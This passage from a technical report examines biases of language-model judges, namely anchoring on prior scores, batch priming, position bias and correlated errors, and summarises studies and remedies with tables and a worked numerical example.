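| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. None of the eight judges is among the newest models.

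It is less clear that the number itself caused the shift. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so the judges may have reacted to the news that an earlier version had failed. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the drop was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by 0.27 points, so the number did matter there. High prior scores or a condition with an irrelevant number would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the study had neither.

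The researchers tried two remedies on that summary, a warning to disregard earlier scores and an instruction to analyse the answer step by step. The prior score lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning, and 0.63 with the step-by-step instruction. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but the overall drop remained.

The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three categories. With the ordinary prompt, a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. When the prompt included the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the label, though the interval includes a change of about 5 points in either direction. A warning that works on one task may not work on another. Deleting the earlier score from the prompt is safer and usually easy.

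### Where anchoring arises and which remedies fail

Language models also show anchoring in tasks other than scoring. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including anchoring, and found each bias in at least some of the models.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. Sixty ask whether a quantity is higher or lower than an anchor before asking for an estimate. The other forty first mention an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the effect was both statistically significant and large. Between 22% and 61% of questions were anchored, depending on the model.

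The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had the lowest rates (22% and 25%), but GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, had a similar rate of 27%. The model with the lowest rate also answered the first kind of question only 30 times per anchor instead of 100, which made it harder for an effect to reach significance.

To find out where anchoring arises, Huang and colleagues corrupted parts of the input to Llama 3.1 8B, then restored its internal activations one place at a time to see which brought back the original answer. Activations for the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the first half of the network's layers. They conclude that anchoring is shallow. This result is tentative because it comes from ten questions and one small model. Words in the question itself also mattered at least as much as the anchor.

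They also tried several remedies on two models. The table shows the share of questions that were still anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Asking the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Giving it background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Giving it another turn to improve its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Training it on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
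| Having it set a standard first, then rethink | 24.7% | 40.8% |

With about 100 questions, a change of 2 or 3 points is only two or three questions. The one large improvement, in the last row, appeared in only one model.

A model's result on estimation questions is also a poor guide to how it will behave as a judge. Llama 3.1 8B was anchored on 35% of the SynAnchors questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25%, but in the scoring experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, Llama's scores hardly changed while DeepSeek-R1's fell by 0.27 points.

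### Other items in the prompt

Teams often save money by putting many items in one prompt. In 2024, *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* reported that this produces threshold priming, a contrast effect already found in people who judge search results. The researchers placed either highly relevant or irrelevant documents before documents of middling relevance. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B scored the same middling documents lower after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones. Llama 2 70B did so only in the shortest batches, and in the longest ones its scores shifted slightly the other way.

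In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce threshold priming by telling models to imitate a personality, such as a very open or a very careless person. The personality that reduced priming most differed between models. The researchers didn't check accuracy, which matters because a judge that gave every document the same score would show no priming.

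More recent models still respond to earlier items. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, a series of yes-or-no judgments in one conversation. When 90% of the earlier verdicts were the same, the chance of a "no" on the next item changed by about 5 percentage points on average. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and the effect was about twice as large on items the model was unsure of. The direction of the effect is uncertain, because Temkit writes that verdicts moved towards the earlier ones, but the paper defines a positive score as a move towards them and reports a negative average. About 7% of the replies were unreadable, and the effect nearly disappears under the least favourable assumption about them.

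Many individual decisions can change even when the average shifts only slightly. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) divided the same 2,000 items into different random batches of 25. On two tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers, regrouping the items changed 11% to 22% of decisions by models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6% to 15% by models with 14 to 32 billion. Trivial prompt edits, such as rewording the instruction, changed far fewer. Yet batching hardly affected the smaller models' overall agreement with human labels, because the changes went in both directions. On an easier task, judging star ratings, only 3% to 4% of decisions changed.

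Reshuffling a batch and taking a majority vote over nine orders left more than half of the changes in place, partly because the batch still contained the same 25 items. Xie and Alanwar recommend putting ambiguous items in separate prompts. Placing the instructions first in every prompt can save money because the software processes them once and reuses the result.

### Which answer comes first

Model judges can also favour an answer because of its position in a pair. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. The first answer's win rate was within half a percentage point of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but differed from 50% by 8 points for GPT-5.4, 13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers switched off reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4, so these models may behave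 differently in normal use.

Position matters more when the choice is difficult. In the same study, swapping the answers changed 9% of verdicts for the median judge on one benchmark and 17% on a harder one. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also concludes that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, which is when a team most needs a reliable judge.

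A team can't rely on another study to tell which position a judge will favor, because the direction of the bias can differ between studies of the same model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model gave 329 inconsistent results when the order was swapped, and in 273 of them it chose whichever came second both times.

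The remedy is to run every pair in both orders. A model judge can do this without remembering the first comparison, so swapping works better than with people. If the judge picks the same position both times, though, the team learns only that position outweighed any difference the judge saw between the answers.

### Errors that more runs don't remove

Running a model judge several times averages out only the errors that vary between runs. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of any judge and was also the most consistent when it repeated the same task.

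In an invented example, a model judge scores 100 explanations. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and is also 0.3 points too high because the explanations share a confident tone that raises the judge's scores. People's scores have a larger random error, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Each person also scores consistently too high or too low, by an amount that varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.6. These personal errors are independent and average zero. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in the average score.

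| Runs of the judge, or number of people | Model judge | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.304 | 0.605 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.191 |
| 40 | 0.300 | 0.096 |

Ten people are more accurate than any number of runs of the judge, although one run is more accurate than one person. The ten people lose their advantage if they share an error too, for instance because they all read the same misleading average in the instructions. If the team is comparing two models, an error of 0.3 on both cancels out, so the judge's bias toward confident answers distorts the comparison only if one model sounds more confident than the other.

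Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's shared error has a standard deviation of 0.4, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5. The error of a five-judge average then has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √(0.5 + 0.5/5) = 0.31. Adding more judges could not reduce this below 0.28, which two judges with independent errors would achieve.

Language models used as judges may well have correlated errors. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared scores for 15 items from a Thai bar exam. Agreement was 0.57 among eight models and 0.36 among three human examiners, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Where the examiners disagreed with each other, the models all leaned towards the same side. That side may have been right, but eight similar verdicts are weaker evidence for it than eight independent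 ones would be.

A model judge can also change during a long project. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing each new version on a fixed set of reference items. If the new version ranks them differently, the team should rescore everything, because adding a constant to the new scores can't restore the old ranking.

### People and model judges together

A common compromise is to have a model judge propose a score and a person review it. This exposes the person to an anchor, and Schroeder and colleagues found that people accepted most of a model's suggested labels. Their experiment used labels, so we can only infer the size of the effect on numerical scores. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that errors compound when a team uses the reviewed scores to train or calibrate the next judge. It suggests leaving value judgments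 to people and having the model find statements with the same meaning across many answers.

A judge trained on biased human ratings may learn the bias. The closest evidence comes from Kern and colleagues, who found that the screen layout raters used affected the classifier trained on their labels. For order effects, the risk probably depends on how the team ordered the items. If each rater saw a separate random order, the order effect is mostly noise that the judge can't learn, because nothing in an explanation shows what the rater saw before it. But if raters always saw the new model's explanations after the old model's weaker ones, the judge could learn to reward features of the new model's style. No experiment covered in this report has tested this directly.

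*DIAL* (2026) estimates the judges' order effects separately, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the results closer to people's preferences. The people making these comparisons don't need to see the judges' verdicts, which avoids anchoring them.

### Checking one against the other

A model judge can help a team find order effects in human ratings because it can score the same items independently of the order in which people saw them. In the earlier example, where average scores fell from 5.2 to 4.6 over a list, the team can use a model judge instead of new raters. If the judge scores each item in a separate prompt and still gives the later ones lower scores, those items are probably worse.

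This is an inexpensive first test with two weaknesses. A judge that uses only the middle of the scale will make a real difference look smaller, and any judge may misjudge some topics that happen to come late in the list. The team should first check that the judge detects differences of this size among items that people rated in separate random orders. If the result matters, new human raters should confirm it.

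Agreement between a language-model judge and human raters is meaningful only if the judge was not shown the ratings or trained on them. Agreement is also weak evidence if the judge and the raters were shown the same prior score, or always shown the new model's answer in the same position. The judge and the raters may also share a weakness without sharing any information. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people missed many factual errors in answers that sounded authoritative, and a judge that missed the same errors would agree with them.

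Low agreement can be equally uninformative. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) compared judges whose prompts revealed the correct label with two people who couldn't see it. For pairs of records that really matched, the correlation between the judges' scores and the people's was only 0.23 to 0.41. The people had given all these pairs high scores, which left little variation for the judges' scores to correlate with, so the low correlation may not mean that the judges anchored on the label.
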